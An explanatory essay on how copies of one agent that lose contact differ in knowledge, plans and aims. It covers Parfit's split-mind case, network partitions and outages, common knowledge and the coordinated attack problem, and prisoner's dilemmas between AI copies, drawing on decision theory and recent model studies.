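# When one agent's copies lose contact: knowledge, plans and identity after a split

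## What does it mean for one agent to be split?

An agent is split when it exists as two or more copies that cannot exchange information. The copies start with the same memories and aims. Once they lose contact, each learns and acts on its own, and one copy's actions can duplicate or undo another's. Brain researchers, computer engineers and philosophers have all encountered this situation, and a short thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit includes most of its features.

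Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagined a man who can disconnect the two hemispheres of his brain at will, and either half can reunite them. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem, so he works on one calculation with each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better result. After the split, each of his two streams of consciousness seems to continue directly from the earlier single stream, except that he loses half his visual field and both feeling and control in half his body. In the stream that controls his right hand, he remembers giving that hand the longer calculation, and he begins it. He can see his left hand writing, so he can tell that the other calculation is under way, but he is not aware of the thinking behind it and may wonder how it is going. When he reunites his mind, he suddenly seems to remember working out two calculations,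 each without awareness of the other.

Parfit later added specific times to the case. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) quotes this version, in which a candidate with fifteen minutes left in a physics exam divides his mind for ten of them.

For those ten minutes, each half of the candidate's mind is a *copy*, one of several running realisations of the same agent that all start from the same memories, aims and way of deciding. (Parfit supposes that half a brain can carry all of this. He chose an imaginary case because the real surgical ones had complications.) A *partition* is a period in which copies cannot exchange information. The ten minutes only come close to one, because each half can watch the other's hand. If the left hand crossed out a whole page, the half controlling the right hand would learn something from it.

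The *common past* is everything that happened to the man before he disconnected. Both copies remember it, including the decision about which hand gets which calculation. A copy's *local history* is what that copy has observed and done, including the common past. The term comes from the study of computer networks. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines it as the information an agent started with together with the events it has observed since. The two local histories are identical at the moment of the split and differ from the first line of algebra onward.

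A *policy* is a rule that the agent adopts in advance and that specifies an action for every local history a copy might have. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) formalize this idea in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for machines that pursue one goal with separate sensors. A local policy δⁱ maps each sequence of observations that machine *i* might make to an action, and a joint policy δ = ⟨δ¹, …, δᵐ⟩ is the list of all the local ones. The man in the exam has hardly any policy by that standard. He has decided which half does which calculation and that the halves will reunite, but not what the right-handed half should do if its method fails after two minutes, which a full policy would also have to cover.

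People who write about AI usually call a copy an "instance", but that term is looser. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a developer may duplicate only a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or the weights and its standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A duplicate without the conversation is not a copy, because it lacks some of the original's memories.

### Where the problem comes from

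In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons treated some adults with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017). Parfit had these operations in mind and quoted a description of their result as "two separate spheres of consciousness".

Engineers took the name "split-brain" from the surgery. They use it for a failure in a cluster, which is a group of computers that share data and work as one service. The link inside the cluster breaks, and each part keeps running as though it were the whole cluster. Oracle's guide to its cluster software (2014) warns that the parts may then corrupt the data they share.

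Philosophers came to the problem through the case of a man who divides like an amoeba. In David Wiggins's 1967 version, each half of a man's brain goes into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life, so it is hard to say whether he has survived as one of them, as both or as neither.

Wiggins's operation has never taken place, and surgeons cut the corpus callosum in only a small number of people, but partitions in computer networks are routine. *The Network Is Reliable*, a survey named after a well-known engineers' fallacy, collects dozens of examples. One study it cites found more than 500 partitions in five years on a single Californian network. They lasted an average of six minutes when software caused them and more than eight hours when hardware did.

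### Knowledge, plans and aims

Separated copies can come to differ in what they know, plan and want. Their knowledge diverges almost at once, even if nothing goes wrong, because one copy only has to see something the other does not.

Different behaviour need not mean a different plan. The man's two hands write different things, but both carry out the decision he made before the split. His plans diverge only when one half drops that decision or adds to it. For example, if the right-handed half finds the longer calculation hopeless and switches to the shorter one, both halves are doing the same calculation and dividing no longer serves its purpose.

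*Drift* is a change in a copy's aims or way of deciding after the partition. A copy will hardly drift during ten minutes of algebra, but drift is a serious possibility over years. Parfit thought that if a mind stayed divided permanently and its halves developed differently, there would be less and less point in speaking of one person.

Copies can work against each other even when their goals haven't drifted apart, and the loss can be as large as if they had. The result of one copy's action often depends on what the other copy is doing at the time, which in turn depends on things that only the other has seen. Sharing a goal doesn't give either copy that information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for AI agents with different goals and "miscoordination" for those that fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and it names unequal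 information as one cause of miscoordination.

### East and West

Consider two copies, East and West, that manage one fund of 100 units. They want the same thing from it: to meet the most pressing requests without paying out money that the fund does not have. Requests arrive at both offices. Either copy can make a payment on its own authority, and as long as the link works each payment shows up at once on both ledgers. The bank settles everything at the end of the day, so during the afternoon neither copy can discover the other's spending by looking up the balance. (That closes the gap that the visible hand leaves open in Parfit's exam.)

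The link fails at noon, when both ledgers read 100. From then on, each copy sees only the requests that reach its own office, and it still pays any valid request that its ledger can cover. Four things might happen in the afternoon.

| Requests after noon | East spends | West spends | Total | State of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 left |
| 80, at East only | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 left |
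| 80, at West only | 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 left |
| 80 at each office | 80 | 80 | 160 | 60 short |

With a working link, the fund would not have been overspent in the last row. Whichever copy paid first, the other would have seen a balance of 20 and refused the second request. Without the link, East's local history is the same whether it alone receives a request or both offices do. In each case East remembers a balance of 100 at noon, has heard nothing from West and has a request for 80. Halpern and Moses observe that what a processor does "can depend only on its local information", and the same holds for East. Any policy that has East pay when it alone receives a request therefore also has it pay when both offices receive one. Greater devotion to the fund's purpose or more careful arithmetic would make no difference. A limit of 50 for each copy, set before noon, would prevent the overspending,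 but it would also force East to refuse a lone request for 80 that the fund could have met.

Whether East notices that the link is down matters less than one might expect. If it has not noticed, it assumes its ledger is complete and pays. If it has, it knows the ledger may be out of date, but it still has to decide. Suppose each office receives a request as large as 80 on one afternoon in ten, independently of the other. When East receives one, it can infer a nine in ten chance that West has not, so paying is a reasonable bet if the request is urgent enough. West reasons the same way when it receives one. On one afternoon in a hundred, both requests arrive and the fund ends up 60 short, even though both copies reasoned soundly.

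East may not even be able to tell whether West is still running. Davidson (1989), in *Replicated Data and Partition Failures*, notes that a computer in a partitioned network usually cannot distinguish machines that are cut off from machines that have stopped, and that a slow reply can look like a partition. This uncertainty led to an outage in December 2012 at GitHub, a company that hosts software code. GitHub kept files on pairs of servers so that one could take over if its partner died. According to *The Network Is Reliable*, a 90-second partition led servers to declare their partners dead and issue commands to shut them down. The partition delayed the commands, and in some pairs both machines kept running as the active one. When the network recovered, the commands arrived and both machines in each of these pairs shut down, which made their files unavailable. Recovery took five hours. The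 outage happened without any drift, since each server was still following the procedure meant to keep the files available.

East and West have overspent, but at the end of the afternoon both their ledgers read 20, so the records agree even though both are wrong. Davidson works through a similar case, in which a bank records one customer's checking account at two sites, each showing $100. During a partition, the customer withdraws $100 at one site, and $25 and then $75 at the other. Both records now show zero, but the bank has handed out $200. Copies that compared only their final balances would not detect the overspending; they would have to compare the payments that led to those balances.

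More often the records disagree, which at least makes the damage visible. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a partition in which maintenance work cut the company's main East Coast data centre off from its network hub for 43 seconds. During that time, the software that decides which database servers accept changes switched to servers on the West Coast. GitHub found that the software had behaved as configured. The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. By the time engineers understood what had happened, the West had taken in nearly 40 minutes of changes that the East lacked. Service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, largely because GitHub put preserving users' data ahead of a quick recovery.

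### How copies differ from a team

So far, East and West could be any two colleagues who can't communicate reliably. Economists study such groups in the theory of teams. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. East and West fit that definition, so the theory's results should apply to them. They also have more in common than the definition requires.

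At noon East and West have the same memories and would make the same decision given the same facts. Two human treasurers who care equally about a fund differ more than this. One may have sat through a meeting the other missed, or remember an applicant who never repaid a loan. They also weigh the same evidence differently, and after years in one office each may still misjudge what the other would do. East can judge how West would handle a request by asking how it would handle the request itself, which is a much better guide than most people have to their colleagues. But East cannot find out whether West has received the request.

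The likeness is also a risk. If one human treasurer is rash and the other timid, the rash one may pay out 80 while the timid one waits for the telephone to work again, and the fund survives by luck, whereas two copies of the rash treasurer will both pay. The copies also share any mistake made before the split. If the agent misread the fund's rules in the morning, both offices apply the misreading all afternoon, and neither can correct the other. Hammond and colleagues list this among the dangers of networks of AI agents, under the heading of homogeneity and correlated failures. They also note that software is easy to duplicate, so AI systems are especially exposed to this danger.

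## What do separated copies still know about each other?

When the link fails at noon, East and West know exactly the same things. By two o'clock their knowledge differs, though East still knows a good deal about West, including what West remembers of the morning and what it wanted from the fund. East doesn't know what West has learned since noon, or how much West knows about East's afternoon. The second gap matters too, because copies that need to act together have to rely on each other's knowledge as well as their own.

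### Five levels of group knowledge

Logicians say that East knows a fact φ, written K₁φ, if φ is true in every situation that fits East's local history. On this definition, nobody can know anything false, and East's knowledge can change only when its local history does. Similarly, K₂φ means that West knows φ. For two copies, the levels of group knowledge that Halpern and Moses distinguish are as follows.

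| Level | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Dφ | Someone who had both copies' information together would know φ |
| Someone knows | Sφ = K₁φ or K₂φ | At least one copy knows φ |
| Everyone knows | Eφ = K₁φ and K₂φ | Each copy knows φ |
| Everyone knows to depth k | E¹φ = Eφ; Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ) | "Everyone knows that", repeated k times, then φ |
| Common knowledge | Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on | Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, without end |

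Each level implies the weaker ones: Cφ → … → Eᵏ⁺¹φ → Eᵏφ → … → Eφ → Sφ → Dφ → φ.

The worst of the four possible afternoons, when each office receives a request for 80, shows how the levels of knowledge differ. East knows about its own request and West does not, so someone knows that fact but not everyone. The requests add up to 160, more than the fund holds. This is only distributed knowledge, because neither copy knows it but anyone with both offices' records could work it out. Both copies do know the weaker fact that at least one office has received a request, because each has received one itself. But East can't rule out that West received no request, in which case West would not know whether any request had come in. East therefore does not know that West knows the weaker fact, so their shared knowledge of it stops at depth one.

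A simple diagram shows these levels. Each of the four afternoons is a point, and a line joins two points if one of the copies cannot tell them apart. East cannot distinguish "both offices" from "East only", West cannot distinguish "East only" from "none", and the remaining two pairs follow the same pattern, so the points form a ring. Everyone knows φ to depth k if φ is true at every point within k steps of the actual one. φ is common knowledge if it is true at every point reachable in any number of steps. In the ring, all four afternoons are reachable, so the balance at noon is common knowledge and no fact about the requests is.

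Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show how much the depth of shared knowledge can matter. Some children have been playing in the mud, and two of them have muddy foreheads. Each of the two can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already knew, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have said yes, so both say yes the second time. Without the announcement, neither would ever have worked it out, and telling each child privately would not have helped.

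When agents share one memory and know only what is in it, all five levels are the same, because whatever one agent knows, they all know, and they all know that the others know it. The two copies were close to this in the morning, when a payment by either appeared at once on both ledgers. For processors with separate memories, Halpern and Moses find that the levels are all distinct, and that for any two neighbouring levels, some task can be done with the higher but not the lower.

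### What stays common knowledge from the past

At two o'clock, the copies still have common knowledge that the fund held 100 at noon. Spelling this out would take infinitely many statements, but an induction rule used by Halpern and Moses covers them all: if everyone knows a fact whenever it is true, then it is common knowledge whenever it is true. Let the fact be "the agent divided at noon, both copies remember that the balance was 100, and neither can forget this". If both copies know that they came about this way, the rule makes this fact common knowledge, and so the balance at noon is too.

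A lot depends on the condition that neither copy can forget. A processor that keeps only its current state may be unable to tell which of two pasts led to it, whereas one that keeps its complete history always knows what it once knew. The copies must also have common knowledge that their memories are perfect. Suppose the agent set a limit of 50 for each copy just before noon, and both copies remember it, but East thinks the split may have damaged West's memory. East then cannot count on West to keep to the limit. If an agent were copied in its sleep and never learned of it, the agent and its copy would have the same memories but no common knowledge about the fund.

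Only facts that stay true can remain common knowledge. It remains common knowledge that the fund held 100 at noon, but the balance may have changed a minute later. The same applies to the copies' aims. At noon, it is common knowledge that neither copy wants to overspend. If East cannot rule out that West's aims have changed by evening, it is no longer common knowledge that they share this aim, even if neither has changed.

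### Silence and what it leaves open

Suppose East receives a request at two o'clock. Without contact, this can't become common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that when a fact becomes common knowledge, the local histories of everyone in the group must change at the same moment, since each of them has to come to know that it is common knowledge. The request changes only East's history. Events that both copies could count on beforehand can still become common knowledge. For example, if they can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

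By three o'clock East has still heard nothing. Like the computers Davidson describes, it cannot tell whether West is cut off, destroyed or just slow, because its local history is the same in all three cases. It also doesn't know whether its own messages have got through. If a message can take arbitrarily long, waiting won't give East the answer, because it would also have heard nothing for three hours if the first message were about to arrive.

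A known limit on delay would change this. If West had to report every minute, and every report were sure to arrive within a minute, then a few minutes of silence would show that West had stopped. GitHub's servers drew that conclusion about their partners in 2012, over a link that gave no such assurance. (A later section deals with the time limits that engineers use.)

### The coordinated attack problem

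A link that usually works but may lose any message is no better than no link for creating new common knowledge, meaning something both copies know, both know that they both know, and so on. The computer scientist Jim Gray formulated the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

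Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time. How long will it take the generals to agree on an attack?

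Two generals can never be sure of attacking together if their messages can be lost. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. After the first, both generals know that A wants to attack. After the second, A also knows that B knows, and after k deliveries they have k levels of knowledge.

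Halpern and Moses use induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack to show that no cleverer exchange would work. If no messages are delivered, B has not heard of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Now assume that k delivered messages are never enough, and suppose that some scheme succeeds with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. In a correct scheme neither general ever attacks alone, so the intended receiver must attack in that case too. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that they never are.

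The proof assumes that the generals start without a plan, but copies may already have one. If the agent decided at noon that both copies would do something at five, they can both do it without exchanging messages. They face the generals' problem only when the action depends on news that one of them receives after the split. For example, East may learn something at three that makes it want to cancel the five o'clock plan, but it will cancel only if it is sure that West will too.

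Halpern and Moses then prove more generally that if messages can fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge even if every message had been lost. They again remove the last delivered message and show that nothing relevant changes. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. In a correct scheme, a general who attacks can infer that the other is attacking, so whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking. By the induction rule, it is then common knowledge that both are attacking.

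The theorem also covers links that deliver every message but with no limit on the delay. Common knowledge can be impossible even when the delay has a tight limit. Suppose a message with no timestamp arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell whether the message arrived immediately, so it has to wait another ε seconds after getting it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge. They would reach it if every message took exactly ε seconds, so the obstacle is uncertainty about the delay.

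The generals can do better if they accept some risk of attacking alone. In the method that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse, the generals exchange messages for R rounds. One of them picks a random secret number from 1 to R and includes it in his messages. Each general keeps track of his level, which starts at 0 and rises to n + 1 when he learns that everyone has reached n. He attacks if he has learned the secret number and his level is at least that high. The generals' levels never differ by more than one, so they act differently for at most one value of the secret number. The chance of that is at most 1/R whichever messages fail, provided the failures do not depend on the secret number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that a general's level equals the depth of his knowledge about whether everyone is in favour of attacking. They also prove that no method can guarantee a risk below 1/R; the best earlier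 lower bound was 1/(R + 1). The lowest risk the generals can guarantee is therefore 10 per cent with 10 rounds and 1 per cent with 100.

### The electronic mail game

The generals require certainty, but few people do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) replaces that requirement with gains and losses. Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. They are playing either game *a*, which is slightly more likely, or game *b*, and only the first player learns which. The gain M is positive, and the loss L is larger.

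| First player | Second player | Payoffs in game *a* | Payoffs in game *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | M, M | 0, 0 |
| A | B | 0, −L | 0, −L |
| B | A | −L, 0 | −L, 0 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | M, M |

The players want to choose A together in game *a* and B together in game *b*, but anyone who chooses B alone loses L. In game *b*, the first player's computer automatically sends a message. Each computer answers every message it receives, and each message has a small chance ε of getting lost. Eventually a message gets lost, and each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

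In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rubinstein proved that if the first player chooses A in game *a*, there is only one such equilibrium. In it, both players choose A no matter how many messages have arrived, though one might expect them to choose B after a dozen.

The argument starts with a second player who has received nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives game *a* a probability of 0.51. If one message in ten gets lost, a second player who has received nothing should be about 91 per cent sure that the game is *a*. The first player chooses A in that game, so the second player chooses A too. Now suppose the first player knows that the game is *b* and has sent one message without getting an answer. Either the message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the answer got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε.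 The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the second player has received nothing and chooses A. Since L is greater than M, the first player should expect to lose by choosing B, whereas choosing A loses nothing in game *b*. The same reasoning then applies to a second player whose first answer has gone unanswered, and so on however long the exchange lasts. Each step works because there are always the same two explanations for silence after a player's last message, and the worse one, that the message itself got lost, is always slightly more likely.

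### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Lederman doubts that these cases show how important common knowledge is. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, he imagines generals who exchanged 17 messages and have to explain to their king why they didn't attack: "With only 17 messages, I just wasn't ready to attack." A general has good reason to attack if he believes that the other will. If an angel visited each general separately and truthfully told him that the other was going to attack, both could reasonably attack without common knowledge. On Lederman's account, people guess how many messages would be enough for the other, and after 17 the guess is easy. This fits the experiments he cites, in which people playing the electronic mail game do coordinate, though less often than when they can communicate openly.

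Lederman also objects to how formal models reach their result. In a standard model, anything true in every possible situation is automatically common knowledge. If a modeller assumes that in every situation each general attacks only if he believes the other will, this rule is already common knowledge before the model is used to derive any more. Lederman constructs a model in which the generals know this rule about each other only to some finite depth, however great, and they attack together without commonly believing that they will.

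I find this a strong objection in the case of armies, but it has less force for copies.

 

East and West have common knowledge of how they both made decisions at noon, so a model that assumes such knowledge describes them fairly well as long as neither could have drifted.

In the electronic mail game, the whole loss falls on whoever chooses B alone. Lederman points out that everyday losses are seldom so one-sided, and this matters more for copies, because copies with the same aims would count any loss as their own. Suppose both copies lose L = 20 from a mismatch and gain M = 10 from a success, and one message in ten gets lost. Let the first copy choose B whenever the game is *b*, and the second choose B if it has received a message. In game *b* their average payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0 if both always choose A, and neither copy could do better by changing its choice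 alone. If the first copy waited for an answer before choosing B, the average would fall to 6.3. Rubinstein's result therefore does not carry over to copies that share their losses, and for them a long exchange of acknowledgements is worse than acting on the first message.

Economists have also varied how the messages work. Lederman reports a 2001 result by Binmore and Samuelson that if players choose whether to send messages, and sending and reading them slightly lowers their payoffs, the stable outcomes are those in which the players coordinate after finitely many messages. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate without much depth of knowledge if messages rarely fail. By contrast, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and more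 than two players, and may hold when players decide whether to communicate. These results don't affect the proof about the generals, which concerns guaranteed coordination. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can make a joint attack highly likely if messages are likely enough to arrive.

### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

If everyone's knowledge must change at exactly the same moment, new common knowledge is impossible in almost every setting, because there is always some uncertainty about when a message arrives or when a listener takes in a sentence. Even the father's announcement doesn't meet this strict requirement. Halpern and Moses therefore define weaker kinds of common knowledge that real systems can reach. Common knowledge of φ is the weakest state X that satisfies X = E(φ and X), meaning that everyone knows both φ and that they are in state X. The weaker kinds keep the form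 of this equation but relax E, the "everyone knows" condition.

| Kind | When each copy knows | A link that can provide it | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound ε | At some moment within the same interval of length ε | Every message reaches all copies, at times at most ε apart | Acting within ε of each other |
| Eventual | At some time or other | Every message arrives, however late | Each acting at some time or other |
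| Timestamped | When its own clock reads T | Every message arrives within a known time, and the clocks differ by a known amount at most | Acting at the same reading on each copy's own clock |

A link that can lose messages doesn't help the generals reach even eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that no scheme can guarantee that both generals will eventually attack if either does, except a scheme in which neither ever attacks.

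Both sides can, however, come to know that the link has failed. In another of their examples, two processors with perfectly synchronised clocks each send "OK" at every tick as long as all the other's earlier messages have arrived on time. If one message goes missing, its intended receiver stops sending, so one tick later the other processor also knows that a message has failed. If East and West had arranged this in the morning, each would soon have learned that the link broke at noon, provided that both were certain to keep running. If West might have stopped, East would have learned only that something had gone wrong.

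In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) redefine common knowledge. They tie each person's knowledge to an event in that person's history, so that the sender *when sending* knows that the receiver *when receiving* knows that the sender *when sending* knew, and so on without end. These events don't have to be simultaneous. A note that takes seven or eight hours to arrive by carrier pigeon can become common knowledge in this sense, as long as pigeons always arrive.

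They apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and must each start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary to the second, who is sure to receive him but may wait between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. In the new sense, it holds between the first general when the emissary leaves and the second general when the emissary arrives, so both can safely prepare.

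This requires that, in any course of history, either both events happen at some time or neither does. Copies that start from the same saved memories on different days could meet this condition if each is certain that the other will be started. A partition breaks the condition for anything East sends after noon, because West may never receive it. Gonczarowski and Moses accept that their definition doesn't help when delivery is uncertain, and think that no notion that held there would deserve the name. They mention a looser idea by Friedenberg and Halpern, which concerns only what each agent believes about the other if and when it acts, and which applies to the electronic mail game.

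Timestamps are the most useful of these devices for East and West, because a plan tied to clocks needs no messages after the split. The agent can decide before noon that each copy will stop making payments when its own clock reads five. If the clocks are certain to stay within a minute of each other, both copies know all afternoon that they will stop at most a minute apart. If West's clock might fail at ten to five, East can't be sure that West will stop at all.

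## Can a copy work out what the others will do?

A clock can coordinate only what the agent settled before noon. When something unplanned comes up in the afternoon, East has to predict West, and its best guide is what it would do itself. The argument runs:

1. East and West decide in the same way.
2. East knows how East decides.
3. Therefore East knows how West decides.

At noon the two decide in the same way by definition, but either may drift afterwards. Even without drift, copies may act differently in the same situation if their decisions are partly random. AI language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a model can read the same text and give different answers. Both copies have the same probability of giving any particular answer.

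East also knows itself less well than it might seem. Agents often learn what they will do in a new situation only once they are in it. East can imagine itself in West's situation, but it may leave out a detail that would have affected its decision. It may also overestimate how similar the two still are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), AI models read other models' answers and reasoning and rated how similar those models were to themselves. On one very hard exam, the ratings were far higher than the models' actual agreement on the answers.

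Even if both premises hold, East can predict only that West will pay if it has a request for 80 and its ledger shows 100. East must still guess whether West has such a request, and the chance is one in ten.

East must also judge which differences between their situations matter. In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines giving one copy a blue hat and the other a red one. The difference in color would probably not affect a serious decision. A light signaling to one copy that the other has already chosen might well affect it, because some people reason differently once they think they can't influence the other's choice.

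And a correct prediction may be no use when the copies need to act differently. If two copies with identical information must each visit a different applicant, any reason East finds for visiting the first is also a reason for West. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with thirteen AI models in games without communication, telling each model that the other players were running the same model. They gave a score of 0 for a baseline Nash equilibrium, 1 for the best joint outcome and −1 for the worst. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models scored above 0 where the players had to choose the same action but below −0.5 where they had to choose different ones. (The next section covers how an agent can divide tasks between identical copies in advance.)

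### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

East and West both care about one fund. But copies with the same aims can still come into conflict if those aims are about themselves. If an agent that wants money for itself is copied, there are then two agents, each of which wants money for itself.

Carlsmith describes a case in which the authorities make a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. They put the two far apart and give them exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars ("cooperate") or take a thousand for itself ("defect").

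| First copy | Second copy | First copy gets | Second copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperates | Defects | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Defects | Cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Defects | Defects | $1,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, defecting brings in $1,000 more, yet both do far better if both cooperate.

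Carlsmith thinks cooperating is obviously right. The copies run the same calculation on the same inputs, so barring a malfunction they must make the same choice. The two middle rows of the table therefore can't happen, which leaves a choice between a million dollars and a thousand. He compares this to having a whiteboard that writes on another whiteboard light years away. To make certain words appear on the copy's board, an agent only has to write them on its own. Leslie (1991) had called this "quasi-causing" and wrote that it isn't true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Evidential decision theory also supports cooperating, because it recommends the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen.

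Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and the first copy's choice has no effect on the second's. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defends defecting for this reason, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be" and however certain they are of deciding alike. Whether or not the million arrives, an agent that takes the thousand has a thousand more than if it had declined.

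Carlsmith replies that this reasoning uses amounts that nobody should expect to receive. Suppose a copy is initially 99 per cent sure that the other will defect. Under causal decision theory, cooperating is then worth one per cent of a million dollars, or $10,000, even though a copy that cooperates is certain to get the whole million.

I find Carlsmith's reply convincing for exact copies, but it leaves a puzzle about what "if I cooperated" means. 

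If a deterministic program defects, supposing that it cooperates contradicts the facts. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that anything can be proved from a contradiction, including both that the twin would have cooperated too and that it would still have defected. Under functional decision theory, a newer rival to both theories, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this means supposing something impossible about a mathematical function, and that the theory still needs a way to work out probabilities under such a supposition.

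Both sides predict that the copies will make the same choice, and disagree only about whether that is a reason to cooperate. If the copies care about their combined money, causal decision theory also recommends cooperating, because cooperating adds a million to the total and defecting adds a thousand, whatever the other copy does.

### When the match is only 90 per cent

Few real copies match perfectly. Suppose that the selfish copies make the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. On the evidential view, the expected payoffs are:

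- cooperating: *p* × $1,000,000
- defecting: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000

At 90 per cent, cooperating has an expected value of $900,000 and defecting $101,000. Cooperating has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He concludes that even a poor replica can create the dilemma, but he still recommends defecting.

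The threshold is so low because the thousand is so much smaller than the million. In another version, each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average and defecting 2 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better only if *p* exceeds 0.75. If the copies match 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is still better, with 0.8 points against 0.2.

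But the advice depends on what "90 per cent similar" means. Some of the models Kundu and colleagues tested assumed that a partner who didn't match would do the opposite. More often, they assumed it would defect regardless. A third possibility is that each copy independently cooperates 95 per cent of the time, so their choices match about 90 per cent of the time by chance.

| Meaning of "90 per cent similar" | Chance the other cooperates if I cooperate | Chance the other cooperates if I defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
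|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice 90% of the time, otherwise the opposite | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Same choice 90% of the time, otherwise defects | 90% | 0% | $900,000 | $1,000 |
| Each cooperates 95% of the time, independently | 95% | 95% | $950,000 | $951,000 |

In the last row, even evidential decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice carries no information about the other's. The theory recommends cooperating only if the gap between the two percentages, multiplied by a million dollars, is more than a thousand dollars. How often two copies have agreed in the past doesn't settle whether it is. Lewis allows for this by averaging the chance of a match given each choice. In the last row, that average is (95% + 5%)/2 = 50 per cent, just short of his threshold.

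Kundu and colleagues told nine AI models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100. Each decision was sampled only ten times, but the differences between models are large.

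The models were worse at taking into account what the score measured. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100.

Training can also change how a model treats its copies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), the researchers had Kimi K2.6 answer each dilemma in a set sixteen times. They graded each answer by how well it would do on average against the other fifteen, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Defecting scores higher against any fixed set of opponents, so the training favoured defection even though a group of cooperators would have scored higher than a group of defectors. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely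 to say that causal decision theory is correct. The researchers chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

### The simulation regress

If East tries to predict West by simulating it, and West decides by simulating East, the simulations never end. The simulated West will simulate East, that East will simulate West, and so on, so neither copy ever reaches a decision.

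Computer scientists study this problem in games between programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with programs identical to itself. It doesn't need to simulate the other program, but it defects if the other's code has even one extra space. A more tolerant program runs the other one and copies its choice. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, explains that two such programs will run forever if they play each other.

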